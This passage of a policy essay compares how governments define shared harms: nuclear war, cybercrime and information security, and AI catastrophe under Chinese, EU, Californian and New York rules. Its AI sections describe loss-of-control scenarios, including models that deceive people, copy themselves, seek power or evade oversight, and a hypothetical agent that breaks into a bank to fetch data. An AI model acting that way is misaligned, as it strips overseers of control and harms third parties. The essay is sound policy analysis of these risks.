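When Reagan and Gorbachev issued the sentence in 1985, they also said they would not seek military superiority, and they agreed in principle to halve their strategic arsenals and to seek an interim agreement on intermediate-range missiles. In December 1987 they signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, more than two-thirds of them Soviet, while inspectors from the other side watched. The two leaders repeated the sentence at the 1987 summit, as the Los Angeles Times' *Bilateral Post-Summit Statement* records, and again in Moscow in 1988.

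The economic pressures and the missiles the United States had begun to deploy in Europe in 1983 also helped produce the treaty. The sentence probably helped Gorbachev defend the treaty to his own generals. If neither side could win a nuclear war, the Soviet Union had no use for more missiles than it needed to deter one, and Gorbachev could give up more of them than the Americans did without admitting defeat.

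The treaty ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of testing and deploying a banned missile. But Presidents Biden and Putin reaffirmed the sentence in June 2021, and in January 2022 all five recognised nuclear powers affirmed it together for the first time. The American statesmen Moniz and Nunn welcomed the joint affirmation as a foundation for new efforts to reduce the risk of nuclear war (*Statement from Ernest J. Moniz and Sam Nunn on P5 Statement*, 2022).

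Seven weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine. Within days Putin ordered his nuclear forces onto a higher state of readiness, and Russian officials went on to make repeated nuclear threats, which the Ukrainian newspaper Telegraf, in *Стоп-сигнал Путіну*, describes as attempts to limit Western military support for Kyiv. Yet in August 2022 Putin repeated the sentence in a message to a UN conference on non-proliferation. He could claim to have kept it, because it forbids nuclear war but not the threat of one. Other governments read the norm more broadly. In November 2022 the G20, which includes Russia and China, declared that threatening to use nuclear weapons was as inadmissible as using them.

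Arms control fared worse during the war than the sentence did. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reports that Trump turned down Putin's offer to keep observing the treaty's main limits because his government wanted a new agreement that included China.

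On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in the Chinese city of Shenzhen, the first meeting between the leaders of these three countries. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) has four short points, and the sentence about nuclear war appears in the last, after one about increasing the supply of petroleum products. The three presidents added only that they would hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Most of the commitments that once accompanied the sentence are gone, including the 2022 statement's ultimate goal of a world without nuclear weapons.

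Each president explained it differently. Xi called nuclear weapons a sword of Damocles over humanity and said that states should completely prohibit and thoroughly destroy them "over time", much the same formula China used in 1964. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that Trump told Fox News that a country needs only about ten nuclear weapons, but that deep American cuts would be hard for him. In Moscow, a state news outlet published Blinova's *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (2026) on the day of the summit.

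The next day Russia's deputy foreign minister said there was no reason to expect negotiations soon. The United States wants limits that include China, China has long wanted the United States and Russia to cut their larger arsenals first, and Russia wants to count the British and French arsenals too. However, Xi left out China's usual refusal to negotiate before the others make deep cuts, which may be significant. The European Council on Foreign Relations suggests starting with an agreement to give notice of missile launches. China already has one with Russia, and it voluntarily notified the United States before tests in 2024 and 2026.

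### Whose survival

Walzer discussed nuclear weapons in *Just and Unjust Wars*, long before he wrote about thick and thin morality. He holds there that soldiers may not deliberately kill civilians except in what he calls a supreme emergency, when a political community faces a danger that is both imminent and of an unusual and horrifying kind, and has no other way to defend itself. He thinks Britain's bombing of German cities, for example, may have been defensible while Britain stood alone against Hitler, but not in the last years of the war, when the Allies could win by other means.

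He then applies the idea to nuclear deterrence. A government that practises deterrence threatens to kill millions of civilians, which would be a monstrous crime if carried out. Walzer concludes that nuclear weapons have made supreme emergency a permanent condition, and that deterrence is a bad way of coping with it, though there may be no practical substitute. "We threaten evil in order not to do it," he writes. He wants governments to look for another way, and he doesn't think fighting a nuclear war could ever be just.

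Walzer justifies the threat by the danger to a political community, not to the survival of humanity. He fears that an enemy with nuclear weapons could blackmail or conquer a country without them. In a 1988 essay, "Emergency Ethics", he explained that a community carries on a way of life from ancestors to descendants, so its destruction is a greater loss than the deaths of its present members. He thinks an individual may not kill innocent people to save himself, but a community facing destruction may do so as a last resort.

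This is a thick reading of survival. It suits a writer who remembers 1940 and who values a people's power to shape its own life above almost everything else. Someone who put humanity first would find deterrence much harder to accept, because it protects particular nations by putting everyone at some risk, including people in countries with no part in the quarrel. Walzer's argument also uncomfortably resembles Mao's, since both men weigh a way of life against an enormous number of deaths. But Walzer regards killing the innocent as a crime even in an emergency, whereas Mao was counting what would make up for the deaths.

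The judges of the International Court of Justice ran into the same difficulty. In December 1994 the UN General Assembly asked them whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. They answered in 1996 that it generally does not. But the court also said, by the president's casting vote after a seven-to-seven tie, that it could not decide about an extreme case of self-defence in which a state's survival was at stake.

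### The four questions

The signatories never had to agree on why nuclear war is wrong. Reagan spoke of praying to God for deliverance from the weapons, and Gorbachev cited Lenin. The wish to survive that Hart describes would have been reason enough for either of them. Xi made his remarks in Shenzhen under the heading of peaceful coexistence, one of four principles for relations between major countries. In Chinese diplomacy, the term goes back to a 1954 agreement with Nehru's India and is tied to respect for sovereignty and non-interference. According to Xinhua's *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump* (2026), Xi also asked the others to respect China's core interests and not to challenge its red lines. On his reading, a government that interferes in what China regards as its own affairs is already neglecting a condition of peace.

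Governments agree that the harm includes an all-out nuclear exchange, but disagree about nearly everything that might lead to one. Beijing objects to first use, and both Beijing and Moscow object to missile shields. In Shenzhen, Trump emphasized keeping nuclear weapons from spreading to more countries. States without nuclear weapons often regard the existing arsenals as the danger. In 2017, 122 governments, a majority of the world's, voted for a treaty that bans possession, which no nuclear power has joined.

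The INF Treaty remains the best evidence that rivals can make real sacrifices to prevent nuclear war. The Soviet Union gave up a class of new missiles and a good deal of secrecy, which its leaders had guarded almost as closely. Today the United States will not give up the option of using nuclear weapons first, because allies depend on it. China will not accept limits that freeze it in third place. Talks require less sacrifice, but governments readily abandon them over other disputes. China broke off arms control talks with the United States over American weapons sales to Taiwan, and Washington ended its talks with Moscow over Ukraine. Beijing and Washington did agree in 2024 to a statement on keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions, which Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) describes as helpful.

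A nuclear war would be obvious without a commission to establish it, but someone has to judge whether a rival is preparing for one or cheating on an agreement. To help with this, the two largest nuclear powers once let foreign inspectors into their missile bases. Those inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Even under the treaties, each government decided for itself what the evidence meant, which is how the INF Treaty ended. The three presidents in Shenzhen showed no wish to change this. In the point just before the one on nuclear war, they stressed the principle of state consent and the immunity of state officials, and warned the International Criminal Court and "other similar bodies" not to abuse their jurisdiction.

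## Cybersecurity or information security: when a shared term covers different harms

Governments that say a nuclear war must never be fought have the same event in mind, but they differ on what counts as harmful use of computer networks. Since 1998 nearly all of them have said they want protection from it. Western governments usually call this "cybersecurity" and have mostly meant protection from attacks on systems and data, such as sabotage, theft and fraud. Russia, China and their partners prefer "information security", which covers the same attacks and also content that threatens political and social stability.

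### A resolution without a definition

Russia brought information security to the UN in 1998 with a draft resolution, which the General Assembly adopted without a vote, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. In the resolution, *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (1999), governments expressed concern that the new technologies could harm international stability and the security of states. They used the term "information security" without defining it, and invited one another to submit definitions of the basic notions.

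In September 2000 President Putin approved an Information Security Doctrine, which gave Russia its own definition of the term. According to a former Council of Europe official writing in Just Security, the doctrine's aims included preventing "illegal informational and psychological influences on the mass consciousness of society". The United States feared that a UN agreement along these lines would help governments censor, and it voted against Russia's yearly resolution from 2005 to 2008. Maurer (2011) notes that the United States reversed its long-standing position in 2010.

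### Harmful information in the Shanghai agreement

The Shanghai Cooperation Organization (2006), a regional security body whose members were then China, Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan, declared that the misuse of information technology could cause world catastrophes as destructive as weapons of mass destruction. Three years later, in Yekaterinburg, the six governments set out what they feared. The Shanghai Cooperation Organization's *Agreement on Cooperation in Ensuring International Information Security* lists six threats:

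- information weapons and information war
- information terrorism
- cybercrime
- the use of a dominant position in the information space against other states
- the spread of information harmful to other states' political, social, spiritual, moral and cultural life
- natural and man-made dangers to the networks themselves

A Western government could accept most of this list. An annex's entry on the fourth threat mentions hidden functions in equipment sold abroad, and American officials later gave much the same reason for keeping the Chinese firm Huawei out of their networks.

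The fifth threat is the one Western governments reject. Under the annex, it includes "distorting the picture of the political and social system of a state", its policies or its people's values. The information need not incite anyone to violence, and the agreement has no test for when a picture is distorted. A government could therefore count a foreign newspaper's report about one of its corrupt ministers as a threat.

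The annexed definitions are just as open-ended. Cybercrime means using or influencing information resources "for illegal purposes", so a member can widen the category by passing a law. Information war includes psychologically manipulating a population to destabilise society. In the English translation, the right to seek, receive and spread information belongs to "each Party", meaning each government, and the law may restrict it to protect national security and public safety. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives the same right to everyone.

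This reading followed protests that brought down governments in Georgia, Ukraine and Kyrgyzstan between 2003 and 2005, which officials in Moscow and Beijing blamed on Western media and foundations. As Walzer would expect, feeling vulnerable shaped what these officials meant by security. But Kyrgyzstan was a member state too, and many of the protesters in its capital would have named their own rulers as the danger. The agreement therefore shows how six governments understood security, but is poor evidence of what their societies thought.

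### Two draft codes and eleven norms

In September 2011 China, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan set out their reading of information security in a draft they sent to the UN General Assembly, the *International code of conduct for information security*. The draft would have committed states that accepted it to help curb information that incites terrorism, secession or extremism, or that undermines other countries' stability or their spiritual and cultural environment. Grigsby, in *Will China and Russia's Updated Code of Conduct Get More Traction*, writes that China and Russia presented the code as their contribution to a new debate about norms.

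Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan joined them in submitting a revised code in January 2015. The sponsors narrowed the clause on curbing information so that it covered only incitement and hatred. They moved political stability to a different clause, in which states promise not to use networks to undermine one another. They also added that people have the same rights online as offline. McKune (2015) compared the two versions in *An Analysis of the International Code of Conduct for Information Security* and still found significant problems for human rights law. But she thought the sponsors might win support, since Edward Snowden had revealed in 2013 how widely the United States spied on networks. The General Assembly adopted neither version.

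The same year, a UN group of experts from twenty governments, including the American, Russian and Chinese ones, reached a different kind of agreement in a report, the UN General Assembly's *Group of Governmental Experts* (2015). In the text on the Cyber Policy Portal, a UN database, the experts only noted the code of conduct, then recommended eleven norms of their own, nearly all about what states do to or with computer systems. States should not damage one another's critical infrastructure, such as power grids, or attack the emergency teams that respond to computer incidents. They should not knowingly let anyone use their territory for wrongful acts against other countries' systems. They should also report weaknesses in software and respect human rights online.

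The experts from rival governments could agree because most of the norms concern particular acts and nobody had to define security first. The first of the eleven norms, as given in ICT4Peace's *Recommendations contained in paragraph 13 of the 2015 report* (2021), is looser because it calls for states to prevent practices "that are acknowledged to be harmful" without specifying who must acknowledge the harm. A later UN text on the Cyber Policy Portal reaffirms the norms as voluntary and non-binding, and its next paragraph draws attention to the 2015 code of conduct.

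### Whether states kept the narrow rules

On 23 December 2015 the General Assembly called on all states to be guided by the experts' report. On the same day hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours. In June 2017 malicious software called NotPetya spread from Ukrainian accounting programs to companies around the world. The United States blames Russian military intelligence for both attacks, and Russia denies responsibility.

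Just Security lists these attacks among many others and concludes that Russia is the largest source of cybercrime. Its writer worked for the organisation whose treaty Russia wanted to replace, so he isn't neutral, but several governments have reached similar conclusions about particular attacks. Other states are under suspicion too. American officials say that Chinese hackers have hidden inside American power and water systems, which China denies, and The New York Times reported in 2019 that the United States had placed its own code in Russia's grid. Preparing to damage a grid arguably doesn't violate the letter of a norm against damaging one.

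Agreements about specific acts have had some effect. In September 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets through computer networks to help its own companies. The security firm FireEye then found far fewer Chinese intrusions, although the decline had begun a year before the agreement. By 2018 American officials were saying that China had broken the agreement. In January 2022 Russia arrested members of REvil, a gang that extorted money by locking its victims' computers, after the United States asked it to act. That cooperation ended when Russia invaded Ukraine the next month.

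States have a poor record of following the narrow wording, but it was useful even when they ignored it. Nobody had to argue about whether a power grid counted as infrastructure, so the only dispute was about who had attacked it. When states disagree over "harmful information", they first have to argue about whether any harm occurred.

### The convention signed in Hanoi

The Council of Europe had already opened a treaty on computer crime, the Budapest Convention, for signature in 2001. It had 82 parties by June 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). Russia helped prepare the convention but refused to sign it, objecting that a clause on reaching data across borders violated sovereignty. In December 2019 Russia persuaded the General Assembly to start work on a worldwide treaty, by 79 votes to 60 with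 33 abstentions. OCCRP's *Critics Say Russia Wants UN Cyber Treaty to Harm Rights, Protect Criminals* points out that 79 votes was less than a majority of the UN's members.

Negotiators struck several crimes from the long list in Russia's 2021 draft. According to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against 'extremism,' 'subversion'*, these included incitement to subversive activity, extremism, the rehabilitation of Nazism, and misleading users with digital information. In August 2024, Russia complained in its *Statement by the delegation of the Russian Federation* that the negotiated draft left out "the most dangerous types of crimes". The General Assembly adopted the convention that December.

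In the UN cybercrime treaty, governments agreed on a list of acts without agreeing on what the acts had in common. The final text, in the Council of the European Union's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (2025), creates eleven offences. Most concern hacking, fraud and forgery; the others are money laundering, the sexual abuse and grooming of children, and the sharing of intimate images without consent. Article 2 defines fifteen terms, but not "cybercrime". Russia considered that word too narrow, so the treaty has a second title about information technology and evidence.

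Qatar did not accept even the whole list. It ratified the convention but rejected all three articles on sexual offences, which it considered contrary to Islamic law and its social values, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*. The articles let states exempt some intimate images that people share with consent, and Qatar may have objected to these exemptions more than to the prohibitions.

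The hardest dispute concerned evidence. The convention requires states to be able to collect electronic evidence of any crime, and to help one another collect it for any "serious crime", defined as an offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years. *The final call* (Walker and Oliveira, 2024) reports that sharing evidence was the main objective of many countries. Most wanted it for ordinary reasons, such as investigating fraud when the swindler and the victim are in different countries and the records, as often happens, are on a server in a third.

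Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and other groups asked governments to narrow the treaty or reject it. They feared that states would use it against dissidents, journalists and security researchers. The treaty makes it a crime to enter a computer system "without right", and lets each state decide whether the crime requires a dishonest purpose. It also lets investigators order service providers to keep surveillance secret, so the people under surveillance may never learn of it.

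The convention has real safeguards. Article 6 rules out any reading that permits the suppression of free expression, conscience or peaceful assembly. Article 24 requires the investigative powers to be proportionate and to comply with international human rights law. Article 40 lets a state refuse help if it has substantial grounds to believe the request was made to punish someone for their political opinions, religion or ethnic origin. Meduza reports that Iran, with support from Russia and others, tried to delete half of Article 6 and all of Article 24, and that more than a hundred countries voted against each deletion. An attempt to remove the ground for refusal in Article 40 also failed.

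But these clauses depend on the governments that apply them. The review that Article 24 mentions, by a judge or other independent body, takes place within each state under its own law. Article 40 allows a state to refuse a political request but does not require it to.

Seventy-two states signed the UN cybercrime convention in Hanoi in October 2025, among them Britain, France, China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The United States did not, though it had not ruled out signing later, according to GI-TOC, a research group on organised crime. *95 quốc gia đã ký Công ước LHQ về tội phạm mạng* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik Việt Nam, quotes a Russian prosecution official who put the number of signatories at 95 in October 2026. That figure is plausible, since Meduza had counted 81 in August and India and Norway signed in September. Only Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam had ratified the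 convention by August, and it needs forty ratifications to take effect.

Russian officials describe the convention in their own terms. In May 2026 a deputy foreign minister called it the first binding worldwide treaty "in international information security", according to the Russian state news agency TASS. The General Assembly has agreed to negotiate a protocol that may add crimes, with a first formal session in January 2027. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) describes the proposals. Russia's covers extremism, public disorder, offences involving historical content, and other intentional, unlawful acts that cause substantial harm. China's would criminalise spreading false information with AI, in line with the political content rules in its own AI law. According to Digital Watch's *UN Cybercrime Convention Protocol talks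 reveal competing visions*, the European Union, Britain and Norway want proof that existing law leaves a gap, and the United States calls the talks premature.

### How a thick reading widens a term

Suppose a Russian teacher moves abroad and writes online that her country's army has killed civilians in Ukraine. If Russia and her new country had both ratified the convention and it were in force, her case could go like this:

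1. The shared text leaves a term open. The convention does not say which acts are serious crimes, only how long the possible sentence must be.
2. A domestic law fills it. Since 2022 Russia has punished "false information" about its army, and the maximum sentence is now at least five years. The teacher's post becomes a serious crime.
3. The duty to cooperate carries the domestic definition abroad. Russian prosecutors ask her new country to preserve her messages, hand them over and help to find out who wrote to her.

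Governments had already used the four-year threshold in a 2000 UN treaty on organised crime, so it was not a Russian invention. Under that treaty, the crime generally also had to cross borders and involve an organised group. Without those conditions, the threshold covers many more crimes.

The last step can also fail. Germany would presumably refuse the request as political, and could also refuse because the post is not a crime under German law. A government with a similar law, or one that wants Russia's goodwill, could treat the request as routine. The convention therefore helps a government enforce a broad definition abroad mainly when the other government already shares that definition or does not mind it. This danger is smaller than some critics describe, but it is serious for exiles, who often can't choose where they live.

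UN Security Council Resolution 1373 followed the same pattern in counter-terrorism. The Council adopted it on 28 September 2001, after the September 11 attacks. It obliged every state to make terrorist acts serious crimes, cut off their funding and help other states prosecute them, but it did not define terrorism, so governments supplied their own definitions. Ethiopia's 2009 anti-terrorism law covered much more than violence, and in 2012 a court used it to sentence the journalist Eskinder Nega to eighteen years in prison. Ethiopia was an American partner at the time and had no part in the Shanghai group. The resolution also called on states not to accept claims of political motivation as grounds for refusing to extradite alleged terrorists, a point on which the cybercrime convention protects dissidents better.

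### The four questions

Western governments usually explain why the harm is wrong by starting with the computer's owner, who has lost money, privacy or the use of a machine. The Shanghai agreement defines information security as protecting "individuals, society and the state", so a state can be the victim even if nobody's computer is damaged. The convention's preamble mentions states, companies, individuals and society, so each government can find its own reason there for calling the harm wrong.

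The two sides disagree mainly about what counts as a harm, though they are closer than their slogans suggest. The Budapest Convention covers sexual images of children, and a 2003 protocol to it covers racist and xenophobic material. The United States would not accept the protocol because of its own free speech law. Just Security's list of Russian cybercrime includes a "troll factory" in St Petersburg that interfered in the 2016 American election, mostly by publishing posts under false names. The Shanghai governments could have called that the spread of harmful information. The two sides still disagree about whether a citizen's open criticism of her own government can be an attack on its security.

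The Shanghai governments will give up some of the free flow of information to prevent the harm. Western governments that signed the convention accepted wider police powers and some loss of privacy. None of the major powers has offered to give up spying, which the eleven norms do not forbid. No government in this case has made a concession like the Soviet Union's in 1987, when it gave up missiles and secrecy.

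Each government still judges for itself whether the harm has occurred. The Shanghai agreement leaves disputes to consultation. Under the norms, the state that suffers an attack has to work out who was responsible, and the accused can deny it. AI incident reporting would have the same problem. The convention lets disputes go to the International Court of Justice, but states can opt out, and all three that have ratified it did so. Outsiders may also have little chance to be heard. In January 2026 governments failed to agree on how campaign groups could take part in meetings about the convention, and one proposal would restrict them from mentioning the situation in any particular country.

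## The Bletchley Declaration and how its signatories define AI catastrophe at home

In November 2023 the British government gathered ministers and officials at Bletchley Park to discuss the most capable AI systems. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), China, the United States, the European Union and 26 other governments warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about systems that might not do what people intend.

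The governments did not define "catastrophic" or say how many people would have to die. They also allowed countries to classify risks and make policy differently according to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". Western governments accepted this latitude at Bletchley, although Western critics had distrusted Asian governments for requesting something similar over human rights in Bangkok thirty years earlier.

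A government could sign the Bletchley Declaration without deciding what it feared. To find out what each signatory means by an AI catastrophe, one has to read the laws and guidance in which its officials tell companies what to look for.

### Fewer dangers, more signatures

At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ministers were more specific. They described models that could help people outside government make chemical or biological weapons, and models that could escape human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves. Twenty-seven countries and the EU signed. China sent a representative but did not sign. Disagreement about the dangers can hardly have been the reason, since four months later a Chinese standards committee published a list that included both weapons and loss of control.

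The third summit, in Paris in February 2025, had a wider agenda. The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) covers only civil uses of AI. In it, the participants praised the earlier work on safety and wrote of AI based on human rights, but they dropped the warning about catastrophe. The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025) lists China, France and India among the signatories, and The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) later put the total at 61. The United States and Britain refused to sign, for nearly opposite reasons. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that nobody would win the AI future by hand-wringing about safety, while the British government thought the statement included too little about national security.

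The United States signed again in New Delhi in February 2026, and Russia, Iran, Cuba, Israel and Ukraine also signed. The AI Impact Summit (2026) named 89 endorsers, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gives a later count of 91. The words "risk", "safety" and "human rights" do not appear in the declaration. Governments at Bletchley had found it especially urgent to deepen their understanding of "these potential risks", but in New Delhi they said that understanding "the potential security aspects" better remained important.

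Most of the new signatories have no company that could build a dangerous model, and they had good reason to care more about access to AI, a subject that takes up much of the New Delhi declaration. The declaration is thin in a different way from Walzer's moral minimum, which people assert against someone who is violating it. Ninety governments could endorse the declaration because it contained no accusations.

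### Eight official texts

TC260, a standards committee under China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, published an AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024 and a second version in September 2025. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, explain that the framework is guidance but may lead to binding standards. China's measures on generative AI, adopted in July 2023 before the Bletchley summit, already bind companies that offer chatbots to the Chinese public. In May 2026 three Chinese agencies added a policy on AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision (The Standard, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, 2026).

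The EU defines "systemic risk" in its 2024 AI Act, and developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice published in July 2025. The American texts come from California (SB 53, signed in September 2025), New York (the RAISE Act, signed that December) and the White House.

| Text | Force | What counts as the danger | How serious it must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, Framework 2.0 (2025) | Guidance | Nearly thirty risks, including political content, lost jobs, cyber attacks, terrorists learning to make weapons, and AI that competes with humanity for control | No number; officials grade risks by how intelligent the system is, what it does and how widely people use it |
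| China, generative AI measures (2023) | Binding | Content that incites subversion or separatism, harms the country's image or undermines social stability; companies must uphold core socialist values | No number |
| China, policy on AI agents (2026) | Government policy | Agents that operate out of control, poisoned data, manipulated algorithms | None reported |
| EU, AI Act, Article 3(65) | Binding | Harm from the most capable general-purpose models to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole | A significant impact on the EU market that can spread at scale |
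| EU, code of practice (2025) | Voluntary | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber attacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation | As in the AI Act |
| California, SB 53 | Binding | A model that gives expert help with such weapons, commits a cyber attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident |
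| New York, RAISE Act | Binding from 2027 | Close to California's, after amendments | Close to California's, after amendments |
| US federal order (June 2026) | Voluntary for developers | Chiefly cyber attacks | Left to a framework that agencies design |

China's framework, the European code and the Californian law all mention weapons, cyber attacks and loss of control. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, finds similar worries in South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and elsewhere, and describes the policies as emerging independently.

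It is doubtful that the signatories drew up their lists of AI risks independently. In the AI Act's passage on systemic risk, European legislators repeat the Bletchley phrase about "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and credit it to international approaches. Chinese and American experts have also been meeting since 2019 to compare their ideas about AI and security. Walzer expects people to borrow from one another, so copying does not refute him. But if officials in several countries took their lists from the same conferences and reports, the similarity of those lists is weak evidence that separate moral traditions came to the same view.

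### Control of what, and by whom

The European code describes loss of control as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The same wording appears in METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a sample policy for AI companies. METR, an American group that tests AI systems, based an earlier version of the framework mainly on a draft of the code. Under California's law, loss of control occurs only if the model evades its developer or user.

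Li Qiang, a specialist in military law who wrote Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), says Chinese writing on AI has no established definition of loss of control. He starts from a scenario in Framework 2.0, in which AI makes a sudden leap in intelligence, gathers resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and seeks power. The framework also applies "loss of control" to knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons that terrorists might get from a model. European and Californian officials would class that as a weapons risk and would say the model was working as the terrorist wanted.

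Li suggests borrowing two tests from international law for when a state controls an armed group. A state has "overall control" if it finances or equips the group and also helps to organise or plan its operations. It has "effective control" only if it gave direct orders for the act in question. Suppose a company deploys an agent to find investment data, and the agent breaks into a bank to get it. The company may have had overall control, since it trained the agent and set its task, but not effective control of the break-in. Officials who agreed that humans must keep control of AI could disagree about whether this company had done so.

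The signatories could also disagree about which humans should control AI. Sheehan and Singer think the Chinese Communist Party fears that AI could escape human control, and therefore the party's control. They infer this motive, since the framework refers only to humans. If they are right, an AI system that served a group of dissidents would alarm officials in Beijing even though the dissidents could switch it off at any time.

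None of the definitions of lost control covers a government that keeps full control of an AI system and uses it to kill people. California's legislators went further and excluded the federal government's lawful activity from their definition of catastrophic risk. They probably did so because a state has little power to regulate the federal government, though a reader in Beijing might take the exclusion as a sign of trust in Washington.

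Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, raise a practical difficulty for all these definitions. Framework 2.0 recommends circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations, but once thousands of people have copied a model, its developer cannot stop every copy. Chinese companies release many of the leading open-weight models, so the difficulty affects China more than most countries. The framework's answer is to better assess how flaws spread from these models, which Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying.

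### Whether persuasion can be a catastrophe

Governments dispute the risk of large-scale manipulation, and California's definition leaves it out, although the GCSP article counts it among four risks that "nobody disputes". American courts protect political speech very strongly, so a Californian law that tried to define dangerous persuasion would soon be challenged in court.

Suppose an AI system writes persuasive, accurate messages about corruption, and a million people join a protest. Under China's 2023 measures, officials could treat the messages as content that undermines social stability, whether or not they are true. The European code addresses the strategic distortion of what large numbers of people believe or do, particularly where they can't detect the influence, because this could undermine democratic processes and fundamental rights. A European official might investigate how the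 system targeted people, but would not regard the protest itself as the harm. One government can therefore use a rule against manipulation to protect itself from its citizens, while another uses one to try to protect its citizens' judgement. The Shanghai agreement's clause on "harmful information" showed how broadly governments can interpret an undefined term like this.

The EU and Chinese rules differ in a similar way on fundamental rights. Article 1 of the Chinese measures also promises to protect citizens' lawful rights and interests, but the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights binds the EU's own institutions, and a citizen can use it against them in court. A Chinese user may be able to complain that a chatbot leaked her address, but she has no comparable way to complain that the government made the chatbot refuse to discuss the Beijing shootings of 1989.

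China's newest rules cover more than political speech. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a draft on chatbots with human-like personalities as a significant step towards regulating addiction and other psychological harm. Insurance Journal's *China Issues Draft Rules to Govern Use of Human-Like AI Systems* (2025) reports that the draft would require companies to remind users every two hours that they are talking to a machine, and would require the chatbots to reflect core socialist values. China has since banned AI partners for minors, according to the newsletter *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

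California had adopted a law on companion chatbots in October 2025 that requires such a reminder every three hours for children. The law doesn't mention socialist values. Two very different governments responded to the same recent experience, lonely people growing attached to software, with almost the same rule. This fits Walzer's account of how moral rules recur better than anything in the lists of catastrophes does, because parents in both countries had seen the harm.

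### Fifty people or all of humanity

Fifty-one deaths would be enough for a catastrophe under California's law. New York's legislature first set the threshold at a hundred people dead or seriously injured, and amendments in 2026 brought the law closer to California's. A company can apply such thresholds, and a judge can check whether they were met. But a poisoning that injured forty people would not count as a catastrophe, and human extinction would be in the same legal category as a disaster in a single building.

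Chinese officials and experts come closer to a survival norm. As the Tsinghua glossary quotes it, Framework 2.0 calls for strictly preventing loss-of-control risks that threaten "the survival and development of humanity". The Chinese words for survival and development, *shengcun* and *fazhan*, are ordinary, but they also appear in the official terms for the rights to subsistence and to development, which Chinese governments have long put ahead of political liberties. The drafters may not have intended the connection. Still, a Chinese official could easily read this sentence as an argument that threats to economic growth belong alongside threats to human life, and an English reader would miss it.

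The strongest statement about humanity as a whole is therefore in a non-binding document, while the binding definition that gives exact numbers sets its threshold far below harm to all of humanity.

Governments agree more easily on which models to examine, and several use the number of calculations used to train them. The EU presumes that a model can pose systemic risk above 10²⁵ calculations, and California's law applies above 10²⁶. According to GCSP, South Korea uses a reference point of about 10²⁶, and China's standards committee has a special tier near it. A number of calculations means the same thing in Korean and in English, so officials have something like the neutral language that Walzer thought impossible for morality. But the number measures the size of a training run, not the harm the model could cause, and a smaller model with better training may be more dangerous.

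### Whether regime type explains the differences

Regime type doesn't seem to explain these differences, since the EU and the American federal government are both democratic but their texts don't resemble each other much. European law imposes duties on developers and protects a long list of interests. President Trump's order of June 2026, as GCSP describes it, asks agencies to design a voluntary arrangement in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. The order centres on cybersecurity and rejects compulsory licences.

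American policy has also changed without any change of regime. Two days before the Bletchley summit, President Biden signed an order that singled out powerful models by three dangers: making it easier for non-experts to produce weapons of mass destruction, enabling strong cyber attacks, and evading human control through deception. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025. His AI plan that July still covered weapons and cyber attacks, and called for testing Chinese models for agreement with Communist Party talking points. In December 2025 he told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. In just over two years, a democracy dropped a definition of the danger very close to the European one and began to oppose its own states' efforts to write theirs.

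Authoritarian governments do not all follow China, either. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates signed the Bletchley Declaration, and GCSP reports that G42, an Emirati AI company, examines a model more closely as it passes set levels of dangerous capability. Several Western companies have similar policies.

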